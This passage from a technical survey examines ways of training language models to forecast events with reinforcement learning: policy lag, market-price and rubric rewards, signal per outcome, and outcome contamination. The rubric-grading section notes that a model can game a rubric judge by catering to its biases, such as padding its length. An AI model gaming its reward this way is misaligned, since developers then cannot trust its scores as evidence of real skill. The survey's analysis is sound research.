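A developer who wants the model to forecast elections or wars needs much longer horizons. If every question took 90 days to resolve and the developer kept making ten updates a day, each reward would arrive about 900 updates after the model wrote the rollout. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) studied a lag of this size by using each batch of rollouts on mathematics problems for 1,024 updates. With the usual clipping range, more and more tokens fell outside the limits and stopped contributing to the updates, and the model's accuracy levelled off early. With a wider range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

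Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to rollouts that had scored below average. Repeated updates made some of their tokens extremely unlikely, with ratios below 1 in 10,000. Everything after such a token follows on from text that the current model would almost never write. GRPO takes no account of this, because it looks at each token's ratio separately. The proper correction for the token at position t would also include the product of all the earlier ratios,

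ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₜ₋₁,

which measures how much more or less likely the current model is to write the preceding text. Small changes add up quickly in this product. If each of 3,000 tokens has become 0.1% less likely, the whole text is only 5% as likely as it was. If each has become 1% less likely, the figure is below one in a trillion. When Tian and colleagues excluded only the extremely unlikely tokens from the update, the model still collapsed. When they excluded the text after those tokens, training remained stable.

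These results are only a rough guide to a real 90-day delay. Each of Tian and colleagues' batches started fresh and aged during training, whereas in steady live training every rollout would already be 900 updates old when the trainer first used it. However, live training would draw on rollouts from many versions of the model, which might make it less likely to suppress the same text repeatedly.

Trainers have several ways of coping:

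- **Train in a few large stages.** Tian and colleagues' own remedy freezes the model while it writes a very large batch of rollouts, then trains on that batch for 1,024 updates with the wide clipping range. At each update it skips any below-average rollout that contains an extremely unlikely token. With four such stages, the method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and took about a third less time. A live trainer could also keep the model frozen until the outcomes arrive, so that each stage begins without any lag. With 90-day questions, however, four stages would take about a year, and by then the developer might well want to start again from a newer model.
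- **Penalize drift.** *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* recommends methods with a KL penalty for very old data. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model.
- **Keep the evidence and discard the reasoning.** Once the outcome is known, the current model can write new forecasts from the search results that the system stored on the forecast date. This removes the policy lag, and the stored results cannot contain the outcome. But it turns live training into retrodiction with frozen context, so the model no longer learns how to search.

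Whichever method the trainer chooses, a question with a 90-day horizon has no outcome for 90 days. Some developers have therefore replaced the outcome with a reward that is available on the forecast date.

### Market prices as rewards

Levy decided to train on market prices after testing how much the luck in outcomes harms learning. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In the second, he treated each answer as a probability and replaced it with either 100 or 0 at random, so an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. In the third, the model was rewarded only for using the correct format, so the reward gave it no information about the mathematics.

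After 512 examples, the first model gave the exact answer about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. Models trained on random draws averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. On average, the noisy rewards were slightly worse than no information. Levy concluded that training on true probabilities is far more efficient than training on outcomes.

The test was harsher than forecasting, because a model that answered 58 instead of 60 got no credit. In a forecast, the same error would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. Levy also used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. By the formula in the previous section, this division moves the training target to 69% for a model whose forecasts cluster around the correct answer of 60%. Some of the harm Levy attributed to noise may therefore have come from the division.

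For real events, Levy used the 512 open Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. A commercial search model, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, wrote a short summary of the news on each. The model in training read the question and the summary, and its reward was the log score, written so that higher is better, with the market price in place of the outcome. He limited the penalty for any single forecast to 5. The model went through the questions once, and the last 128 served as the validation set. Levy trained each size of model twice, with these average scores:

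| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (for comparison) | −0.62 | |
| *Always answering 50%* | −0.693 | |

The last row can be calculated directly, since with natural logarithms a forecast of 50% scores −0.693 whatever the price. All three Qwen models started far below that score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model when Levy finished the thesis in October 2025, was only slightly above it. A few confident mistakes can lower a logarithmic score this much, so part of the improvement must have come from learning to avoid extreme forecasts.

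Models of all three sizes ended up at about the same level. Levy took this to mean that the short summaries were limiting their performance. A further experiment supports this explanation, since longer summaries improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more than they improved the small trained models. But the models may also have learned what a heavily traded share typically costs. If the prices averaged 10%, a model that always answered 10% would score about −0.33 without reading anything.

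Bad summaries caused errors. One question asked whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The summary wrongly stated that strikes on the day of the ceasefire had already resolved the question as Yes. A trained model gave Yes a probability of 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy reported the opposite fault in eight of 1,024 summaries, which contained the market price or a figure close to it. Four of the eight belonged to the experiment in the table, and he calculated that they could change the difference between two models by at most 0.039. That limit averages their effect over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 validation questions, the limit would be 0.156, still less than the trained models' lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

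Levy had first tried retrodiction, and it failed. He trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, rewarded them according to the actual outcomes, and let them read versions of Wikipedia articles dated before the forecast. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which he blamed on noise in the outcomes.

The two experiments are not a comparison of open and resolved questions, because almost everything else differed too. One used prices as labels and the other used outcomes. One gave the model a finished summary, while the other required it to pick Wikipedia articles. The questions also came from different sites, and the Polymarket ones were the most heavily traded of all. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the failure, since Turtel and colleagues trained successfully on outcomes with 10,000 questions, and Thinking Machines Lab's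 recipe works with about a thousand.

It is also strange that the models settled on answering 50% every time, because a model can beat that score just by learning the base rate, unless Yes and No are about equally common. GRPO may have kept them there. An overconfident model quickly learns that 50% is a safe answer. Once all the rollouts on a question give 50%, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the update has nothing to reinforce.

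In the 2026 note, Levy regretted not removing the division by the standard deviation and wrote that keeping it weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. But the division usually pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so it does not readily explain the models that settled on 50%. He also regretted not separating the training and validation questions by date, though in his later experience this makes no practical difference. A cleaner experiment would be to wait for the same 512 markets to resolve and then train a second model on the same summaries, using the outcomes instead of the prices.

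### Grading the reasoning

A price is available only where people trade, and a model that learns to match it also learns the market's mistakes. Some developers instead have a second language model grade the reasoning behind a forecast against a rubric, a list of scored criteria. UniPat AI (2026), a start-up, describes such a method in a press release for its forecasting model EchoZ-1.0. The model makes forecasts about open questions, and the grader scores its reasoning without waiting for the outcome. (People can react to a forecast published before an event and so change what happens, whereas a replayed forecast cannot influence anything.)

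Outcomes still help shape the rubric. According to *Echo*, Machine Heart's article about the system, a language model proposes criteria, and the grader uses them to score various models' reasoning from 1 to 5. UniPat AI then compares the models' ranking by these scores with their ranking by actual forecasting results, and revises the criteria to bring the two rankings closer together. It does this separately for each subject. The rubric for politics has 20 criteria, one of which is whether the forecaster distinguishes what politicians post on social media from what they do.

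A rubric can pass this test without identifying good reasoning. Stronger models may write longer or better organized answers, so criteria that reward length or organization would also rank the models correctly. If the ranking contains only about a dozen models, as UniPat AI's public leaderboard does, some criteria will match it by chance. EchoZ-1.0 leads that leaderboard by only 2 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 50.3% of head-to-head comparisons with the runner-up.

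*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in much more detail. To organize long research, the model can call a tool that condenses its work into a "belief state" containing its current probabilities, the evidence for them, a record of its searches and a list of what to look for next. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from this summary. Each call ends one segment of the rollout, and a judge, the language model GLM-5.2, grades every segment separately.

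The rubric covers five areas: the choice of searches, the handling of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the belief state. Each area has three criteria, which the judge scores 0, 1 or 2 without being given the outcome. The reward for a segment is the share of available points it earns, but a serious fault, such as an invented fact, sets the whole reward to −1.

Chai and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on example rollouts, which the judge had checked for invented facts and similar errors. They then trained it with the rubric on 680 questions that were still open, with live web search. They used GRPO in one version and PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate the average reward, in another. They tested the models on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket, with these Brier scores:

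| Model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no belief states | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Trained with the rubric (PPO), no belief states | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Trained with the rubric (GRPO), no belief states | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Original model with belief states | | 0.193 |
| Fine-tuned on examples, with belief states | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then trained with the rubric (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
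| Then trained with the rubric (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | | 0.134 |

The best version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205. It also beat its judge, GLM-5.2, which scored 0.174 as a forecaster on the Polymarket questions, so the training did more than copy the judge's forecasting ability. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the rubric. On Polymarket, the belief states and the examples lowered the score from 0.221 to 0.162, and PPO with the rubric then lowered it by another 0.015. On ForecastBench, nearly all of the improvement came from that last step.

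The results also depend heavily on the training method. Without belief states, PPO made the Polymarket score worse and GRPO made it much better. With belief states, PPO did better than GRPO. Chai and colleagues attribute PPO's success with belief states to more frequent feedback, since the judge grades each segment and not just the whole rollout. But the models with belief states also benefited from the examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the segments. The 126 Polymarket questions cover only six days, and differences of one or two hundredths on so few questions could easily be due to chance.

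Chai and colleagues also worked out when grading a segment is better than waiting for the outcome. Let V be the expected final reward, given everything the model has done so far. The ideal grade for segment k is the amount by which that segment changes the expectation:

rₖ = Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ.

Such grades give each segment the same average update as outcome rewards, but without the noise from luck after that segment. An imperfect rubric still helps if its errors add less noise than the grading removes.

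A careful search that finds nothing useful barely changes the expected reward, so its ideal grade is near zero, but the actual rubric would give it high marks for good method. The proof therefore shows what a perfect rubric could do and does not establish that this one meets the condition.

Their case against outcome rewards has a similar weakness. In 150 rollouts on 30 open questions, they found that forecasts with flawed reasoning picked the correct outcome about as often as those without detected flaws. They concluded that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. But if the flaws make no difference to accuracy, rewarding a model for avoiding them will not improve its forecasts. The sample is too small to show whether the flaws affect accuracy.

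A model can also exploit a rubric. The resolver in *Future-as-Label* never saw the forecast, but a rubric judge grades only what the model did and wrote, so the model can earn more reward by catering to the judge's biases. After rubric training, responses were 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO. The added length may reflect more thorough work, since scores also improved, but we would also expect it if the judge favored longer explanations.

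Chai and colleagues did not train a version of the model on outcomes, so we can't tell from their experiment whether training with the rubric is better than waiting for questions to resolve. They could have added this comparison fairly easily, because many of their training questions resolved within three to seven days. They would have needed to train the same starting model on the same 680 questions, with Brier scores in place of the judge's grades.

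## How much training signal each regime yields

A long resolution time delays the start of training but doesn't lower the number of questions graded per day after that. Suppose a developer gives a model 500 new questions every day, and each takes 90 days to resolve. No outcomes arrive for the first 90 days, but then 500 arrive every day, as many as if the questions had resolved overnight.

It does limit how often the model can learn from its forecasts and try again. In one such round, the model makes forecasts, the outcomes change its weights, and the changed model makes new forecasts. A round can't be shorter than the horizon. The table assumes that every question resolves on schedule and that the developer updates the model just before it answers the next questions:

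| Horizon | Graded questions per day | Wait before the first update | Questions open at any time | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 1 day | 500 | 365 |
| 7 days | 500 | 7 days | 3,500 | 52 |
| 30 days | 500 | 30 days | 15,000 | 12 |
| 90 days | 500 | 90 days | 45,000 | 4 |

With 90-day questions, the developer can still update the model every day, but each update uses forecasts from a three-month-old version. Suppose that in January the model forecasts inflation from headlines alone. In April, training on the outcomes teaches it to look up the official figures. If it then misreads those figures, the first outcomes that could correct the new mistake arrive in July. Asking 5,000 questions a day would make the April correction more reliable but wouldn't make the July correction come any sooner.

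Training on whichever questions resolve first would shorten the initial wait but bias the sample. The Starship question resolved early because the rocket flew. If it hadn't flown, the question would have resolved No only at the deadline. The first outcomes from a new stream of such questions are therefore mostly Yes, and a model trained on them learns to overestimate how likely events are. The bias fades once the stream has run longer than the horizon, because No outcomes from older questions then arrive alongside early Yes outcomes from newer ones.

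A round of retrodiction takes only as long as its computation. Ye and colleagues ran 120 steps in about 62 hours on 136 graphics processors, or about half an hour per step. With 90-day questions, 120 rounds of live training would take almost 30 years.

The blog post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes a compromise. The developer writes research summaries while the questions are open, waits a few months for the outcomes, and then trains a model to forecast from the summaries. The first update comes as late as it does in live training, but after that the developer can run as many training rounds as the hardware allows.

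### An eight-day live run and a replayed one

FutureWorld, the live environment with a one-day horizon, yields about 322 graded questions and 1,287 graded rollouts a day. The table compares its eight days of training with the run in which Afifi and colleagues trained a model to search on resolved Polymarket questions:

| | FutureWorld, eight days | Afifi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graded questions | about 2,570 | about 2,110 |
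| Rollouts per question | 4 | 8 |
| Graded rollouts | about 10,300 | 16,896 |
| Horizon | 1 day | 7 to 90 days |
| Rounds | 4 | up to 33 |

In little more than a week, the live run graded more questions than the replayed run, and Han and colleagues needed only two A100 graphics processors for it. At that rate, FutureWorld would take 16 days to match the 5,120 training questions of *Future-as-Label*. It could go faster by keeping more of each day's candidate questions, though many of the candidates are near-duplicates.

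FutureWorld completes four rounds in eight days because the model answers each day's questions half an hour before the previous day's outcomes arrive. Monday's outcomes therefore can't improve its forecasts until Wednesday. Asking the questions at 21:00 instead would roughly double the number of rounds with no downside.

Looking again for missing outcomes on later days would also save some of the 713 finished rollouts that the system discards each day.

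The two runs differ most in their horizons. To repeat the replayed run live at FutureWorld's rate, a developer would need about a week to ask the questions and up to 90 more days to get the last outcomes. The developer would end up with the same number of graded questions, but the model would have made all its forecasts before it could learn from most of the outcomes.

### Running the same experiment again

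Developers usually need more than one attempt to get a training method right, and retrodiction lets them train again on the same questions with one setting changed. Ye and colleagues used the same collection of past events to train models with and without the division by the standard deviation, with and without a notebook, and with one forecast date per event or several.

A developer working with live questions could run such variants side by side on each day's questions. But if the result of one experiment suggests another, the questions will have changed by the time the second one runs, so the two results are not directly comparable. The developer can store the old questions with their search results and reuse them, but would then be doing retrodiction.

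FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, describes the same advantage in testing. It says live iteration yields "a few noisy readouts a year", whereas it can test a change within hours on its benchmark of 1,907 past questions, which uses a frozen copy of the web. One run of the benchmark costs about $2,000 with a leading model. The company also found that forecasting systems rank in much the same order on past questions as on live ones.

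Repeatedly testing changes on the same questions can make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes that have no real effect, and each shifts the Brier score on a single question by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,907 questions, the best of the 20 will appear to improve the average score by about 0.004. The developer needs a fresh set of questions to find out whether the improvement is real, and live questions provide a constant supply.

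### The shortage of good past questions

Retrodiction can in principle draw on years of history, but a model's knowledge cutoff rules out most of it, and much of the rest is of little use. In Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026. Removing duplicates left 304,000, and then removing questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600. Mantic also dropped questions it considered low in quality, such as what someone will say, how many views a video will get or what a price will be the next day. This left about 3,900 questions, fewer than one in 200 of the original total.

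Many of the question types that Mantic rejected suit live training because they resolve quickly. FutureWorld includes questions about the next day's temperature in Dallas, and its daily test covers hog prices and the words that Google's executives will use on an earnings call. Mantic would have discarded all three. A developer who applied Mantic's standards to live training would get far fewer than 322 graded questions a day from such sources, and would wait longer for many of the outcomes.

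To make up the shortfall, Mantic had language models write 45,000 questions from the news. One was how many vessels would still be in the Persian Gulf, according to the latest figure from Japan's foreign ministry as of 30 June 2026. As training went on, the model's scores rose both on generated questions it had not trained on and on questions from the public sites.

Research tools were another bottleneck. Training ran thousands of rollouts at once, each with its own searches, and outside data services limit how many requests a customer can make. Within those limits, the run would have taken about nine years, so Mantic keeps its own dated copies of the data, including 1.32 terabytes of Wikipedia's revision history. Wikipedia's public interface can search only the current version and returns old versions one page at a time. With Mantic's copy, the model can search the whole encyclopedia as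 it stood on any past date. Mantic also used asynchronous training, in which the model keeps writing new rollouts while the trainer updates the weights. This made experiments three times as fast but introduced a small policy lag, so replayed rollouts can also be slightly out of date.

Live training doesn't need such an archive, because the current web is the right source. FutureWorld runs 2,000 rollouts a day, few enough for an ordinary commercial search service to handle.

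Inkling 2 Small, which Mantic trained, does its own research and forecasting in a single rollout. It became about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. The test used 200 numerical questions with forecast dates after 15 September 2026, the model's knowledge cutoff. The cost advantage is clear, but a test of 200 questions could easily fail to detect a modest difference in accuracy.

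### Several forecasts from one outcome

Using each event more than once also stretches a limited supply. In ALPHABET, Ye and colleagues had a model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, searching only the news available on each date. They then graded every forecast against the outcome. This turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks, with three to ten dates per event.

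They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, and tested it on events from March to May 2026 from two collections, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. These are the Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Training | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| 52,183 generated questions with fixed research | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| 1,028 events, one date each | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| 1,028 events, several dates each | 0.626 | 0.528 |
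| *Equal probability for every option* | 0.771 | 0.680 |

The full method raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% on Forecast-Dojo and from 51.3% to 57.9% on FutureX. To measure how much of this improvement came from using multiple dates per event, Ye and colleagues trained a second model on one date per event, with equal numbers of early, middle and late dates. Both models generated the same number of rollouts per step. On Forecast-Dojo, training on one date produced about 60% of the full method's improvement in both accuracy and Brier score. On FutureX, it produced about 86% of the improvement in Brier score but only 29% of the improvement in accuracy. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts on Forecast-Dojo, improving the Brier score by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 when it was within three days.

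Some of that benefit may come from less repetition. Each step used 128 tasks, so the single-date model went through its training set every eight steps, and the other model every 31. Repeated passes can make a model memorize outcomes, as Turtel and colleagues found in 2025. Ye and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on separate validation events, which limits the harm from memorization but may not remove it. Training on 3,965 different events with one date each would show how much a new date helps compared with a new event.

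The row with 52,183 questions shows why the number of questions alone can be a misleading measure of training signal. Ye and colleagues trained that model by applying the OpenForecaster recipe to the same starting model. It learned to answer from fixed passages and never practised searching. In the test, it used research tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the recipe, though, because it teaches a model to give one answer and its confidence in that answer, and the scoring on Forecast-Dojo divided the remaining probability equally among the other options, about seven on average.

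The scores were slightly worse, at 0.630 and 0.545, when the model had a notebook that carried its notes from one date to the next. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because each reward applies only to that date's forecast, so the model isn't rewarded for writing a note that improves a later forecast.

Live training can use the same trick. If a developer repeats a 90-day question every week, they can score about 13 forecasts against one outcome, and the last forecast is only days old when the question resolves. But all 13 scores depend on the same events. If an unexpected resignation settles the question, every sensible forecast scores badly. Ye and colleagues show that sharing an outcome doesn't bias the training, since each score is still right on average. But because questions repeat, their 3,965 tasks contain only 1,028 separate outcomes.

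### How little one outcome reveals

The number of separate outcomes matters because each is a very noisy grade. Take again an event with a true probability of 70% and forecasts of 70% and 90%. The bolder forecast's Brier score is better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't. The accurate forecast therefore loses seven times out of ten, yet its average lead is

0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04.

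From one question to the next, this lead varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.183. Over n independent questions of this kind, the standard error of the average is 0.183/√n. For the lead of 0.04 to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, n must be

(2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84.

In general, telling the true probability p from a forecast that is off by d takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² questions. Halving the error quadruples the number:

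| Size of the error | Average lead of the accurate forecast | Questions needed | Time at FutureWorld's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.04 | 84 | less than a day |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 336 | 1 day |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,344 | 4 days |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 8,400 | 26 days |

So a few hundred questions can correct gross overconfidence, while fine calibration takes thousands. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the model makes the same error on every question and that the questions are independent. In practice, a model can learn about central banks, for example, only from the few questions that concern them, and one fall in the stock market can settle dozens of questions on the same day.

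By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.004 in Brier score takes roughly 840 questions at p = 0.7. This is consistent with *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), which reports that its benchmark of 1,417 replayed questions can detect differences of that size.

More rollouts per question don't reduce this noise. The 16,896 rollouts in the run by Afifi and colleagues cover only about 2,110 outcomes, and if an outcome is a fluke, all eight rollouts on that question are scored against it. Turtel and colleagues point out that comparing forecasts within a group reduces the variance. Subtracting the group's average score removes the part of a surprise that lowers every forecast's score equally, but the surprise still affects which forecast scores best. The figure of 84 questions already includes the benefit of comparing forecasts directly.

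A live stream of questions adds new outcomes every day, which a second pass through old questions does not. This is the strongest quantitative argument for live training, if the new questions are worth learning from.

### Adding a reference forecast to the reward

Mantic found the same noise in numerical questions. In its simulation of 250 outcomes, an overconfident forecast beat the correct one 60% of the time, even though the correct one's average log score was better by 1.16. To make the reward steadier, Mantic has an ensemble of leading models research and forecast each training question. It then combines the usual log score with the average score that the model being trained would get if the ensemble's probabilities were right.

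Let f be the model's forecast, q the reference forecast and w the weight on the actual outcome. If the weights add up to one, the reward is

w × log f(outcome) + (1 − w) × Σₓ q(x) log f(x),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Only the first part depends on luck. If p is the true probability, the forecast with the highest expected reward is

w × p + (1 − w) × q.

The reward therefore pulls the model toward the reference, which helps only as far as the reference is accurate. The next table returns to the event with a true probability of 70% and gives the outcome and the reference equal weight. It uses the Brier score, for which the best forecast is the same:

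| Reference forecast | Best forecast for the model | Average lead of 70% over 90% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.04 | 21 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.02 | 84 |
| 90% | 80% | 0 | no number is enough |

A perfect reference cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter. A reference that is 10 points too high eliminates that reduction and leaves the model with a bias of 5 points. If the reference is 20 points too high, the accurate forecast and the overconfident one earn the same reward on average, so more data will not help.

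*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as trading variance for bias, and the same tradeoff applies to an ensemble's forecasts. An ensemble's advantage over a market is that it can forecast any question, including the 45,000 that Mantic generated. But its members use the same research tools as the trained model, so they may all miss the same evidence. If the trained model finds something they missed, the reference part of the reward penalizes it for departing from their forecasts. A member with a later knowledge cutoff might also have learned the outcome in training, and its forecast would then contain hindsight.

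In live training, the reference part of the reward would be available on the forecast date. A developer could update the model with it immediately and add the outcome part when the question resolved. Until then, the model would learn only to imitate the ensemble.

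## Outcomes already stored in the model's weights

Retrodiction assumes that the outcomes of the questions aren't already stored in the model's weights. Developers usually try to ensure this by choosing questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the training data can still contain the answer to a question that passes this check.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Companies publish a cutoff to warn users that later information may be missing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this doesn't guarantee the model contains no later information. The date may cover only the pretraining text, and the people whose preferences shape the model afterwards may have mentioned more recent events. In one example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, in line with OpenAI's documentation,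 and reported no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. It could still have guessed the day, since the press was already discussing a November meeting in October.

Asking the model for its cutoff is no safer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025), the OpenForecaster paper, notes that Qwen3 has no official cutoff and gives inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Grok-4 gives November 2023 but can answer questions about the news until late 2024, according to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025). This benchmark has 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, and uses an algorithm to find dates at which a model's answers suddenly get worse. For gpt-oss-120b,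 the model that Mantic trained first, it found one such date, in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI had declared. It found two for Claude Sonnet 4, whose average score, out of a possible 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024.

A sudden drop in a model's scores shows where most of its knowledge ends, but a trainer needs to know the latest date it knows anything about. gpt-oss-120b still scored 0.19 on the months after September 2023, which may reflect some lucky guessing and some real knowledge. Simple questions can also fail to reveal what a model knows. *ViAdminShift* (2026) found that most models that knew about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform still described the old map unless the question mentioned the reform.

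The release date is a safer bound than the stated cutoff. Weights that a developer could download in April 2025 can't contain news from May. The bound is weaker for models that run on a company's servers, since the company can add facts to the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked Claude prompt that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff. A trainer who uses the release date also loses every question between the cutoff and the release. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months after the stated cutoff instead, though they note that newer models come out so soon after their cutoffs that the two rules may be effectively the same.

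The trainer also needs to check the right date, because a model may already know the answer to a question that resolves after its cutoff. Suppose a model's text really ends on 31 December 2024, and a trainer gives it a simulated forecast date of 1 October 2024 and asks who will be the US president on 1 February 2025. The question resolves after the cutoff, but the model has read the election result. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore excludes any question that opened before the tested model's cutoff, and reports that leaving such questions in can substantially overstate the ability of recent models. That filter is stricter than necessary, because if the forecast and resolution dates are both after the cutoff, whatever the model read about the event is legitimate background.

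The question's own date can be wrong too. Chandak and colleagues wrote their training questions from news articles, some of which report events late or look back at old ones. They had a language model propose a resolution date for each question and used that date or the article's, whichever was earlier. To save money, they did no further checks on the training questions. If the model missed that a March 2025 article was about a 2023 event, the question got a date well after the event.

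### What recall does to training

In a test, contamination inflates the score and leaves the model as it was. In training, it changes what the model learns.

Suppose the developer reuses the Harrow Bridge question, with a forecast date of 15 May 2026, but trains a newer model whose training text runs to August. If the model recalls the reopening in all four rollouts and forecasts 97%, 98%, 99% and 99%, the rewards are nearly identical and no advantage is larger than 0.0006, so the model learns almost nothing from them. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify these tiny differences, so Chandak and colleagues left that step out.

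The damage is greater when only some of the rollouts recall the outcome. Suppose two of them recall it and give it 99%, while the other two reason from the evidence and put the chance of reopening at 60% and 70%. The true chance on 15 May was again 70%. Averaged over both possible outcomes, the advantages are −0.11 for the 60% forecast, −0.10 for the 70% forecast and +0.11 for each rollout that recalls the outcome. The 70% forecast is the best possible from the evidence, and it would have had the highest average advantage without those two rollouts. Instead, its advantage is negative whichever outcome occurs, and training reinforces whatever text led those two rollouts to recall the outcome.

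A model can also learn the wrong level of confidence. Imagine 100 training questions, of which the model half-remembers 40. On those, its first impression of the answer is always right. On the other 60, which it knows nothing about, its first impression is right 65% of the time. The model can't tell a memory from a hunch, so it states the same confidence in every first impression. Over the whole set, these impressions are right 79% of the time, and training therefore pushes the confidence towards 79%:

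| Brier score | 40 remembered questions | 60 unknown questions | All training questions | Real future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 79% confident | 0.044 | 0.247 | 0.166 | 0.247 |
| Always 65% confident | 0.123 | 0.228 | 0.186 | 0.228 |

The 79% policy scores better in training but worse in use, where it barely beats answering 50% to every question. A model that could recognize which outcomes it had memorized would avoid this by answering 100% on the 40 questions and 65% on the 60, and the only loss would be the wasted rollouts.

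The vanishing updates and the reward for recall follow directly from the GRPO formula, but the overconfidence on unknown events is an inference. Measuring it would require training the same model separately on clean and contaminated forecasting questions, which none of the projects described so far did. The closest measurement comes from mathematics, where *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even random rewards seemed to improve Qwen models, but only on benchmarks the models had probably seen. Reinforcement learning can apparently draw out memorized answers even when the reward contains no information about them.

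### Outcomes learned during training itself

A model that starts out knowing none of the outcomes can still learn some of them during training. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who will win an election and is later asked who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in chronological order prevents this, but by the time the model reaches a question it may have learned everything up to the week before, so it practises only short-range forecasting. Lawrence Phillips, a co-author of FutureSearch's first benchmark of past questions, expects that training in a naive set-up would partly improve the model's judgement and partly teach it what happened after the cutoff.

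How much a model memorizes this way is unclear. A survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), cites work that found minimal evidence that models memorize reinforcement learning data, but it also says that little research exists. However, the model also trains on its own text, and *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) shows that models can memorize false statements from their own rollouts. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, and the models did not forget the false facts as training continued. A KL penalty on drift hardly helped. Something similar could happen in forecasting whenever a rollout invents a fact and then gets the outcome right, but this is also an inference.

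Hindsight may have inflated one published result. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the questions in Mantic's first training run dated from August 2024 to December 2025. The test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, in the middle of that period. The model had not trained on the test questions, but it could have learned how a dispute in the spring ended from a training question about the autumn. Hindsight probably doesn't explain most of the 7-point improvement, because it should help most when a model has no other information, and the model trained without research improved by only 3 points.

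### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a prompt could make a model ignore everything after a chosen date, cutoffs would hardly matter, and trainers could use decades of history. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before all nine models' cutoffs and 276 after all of them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the older questions than on the newer ones.

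Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap, leaving about 0.07. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference.

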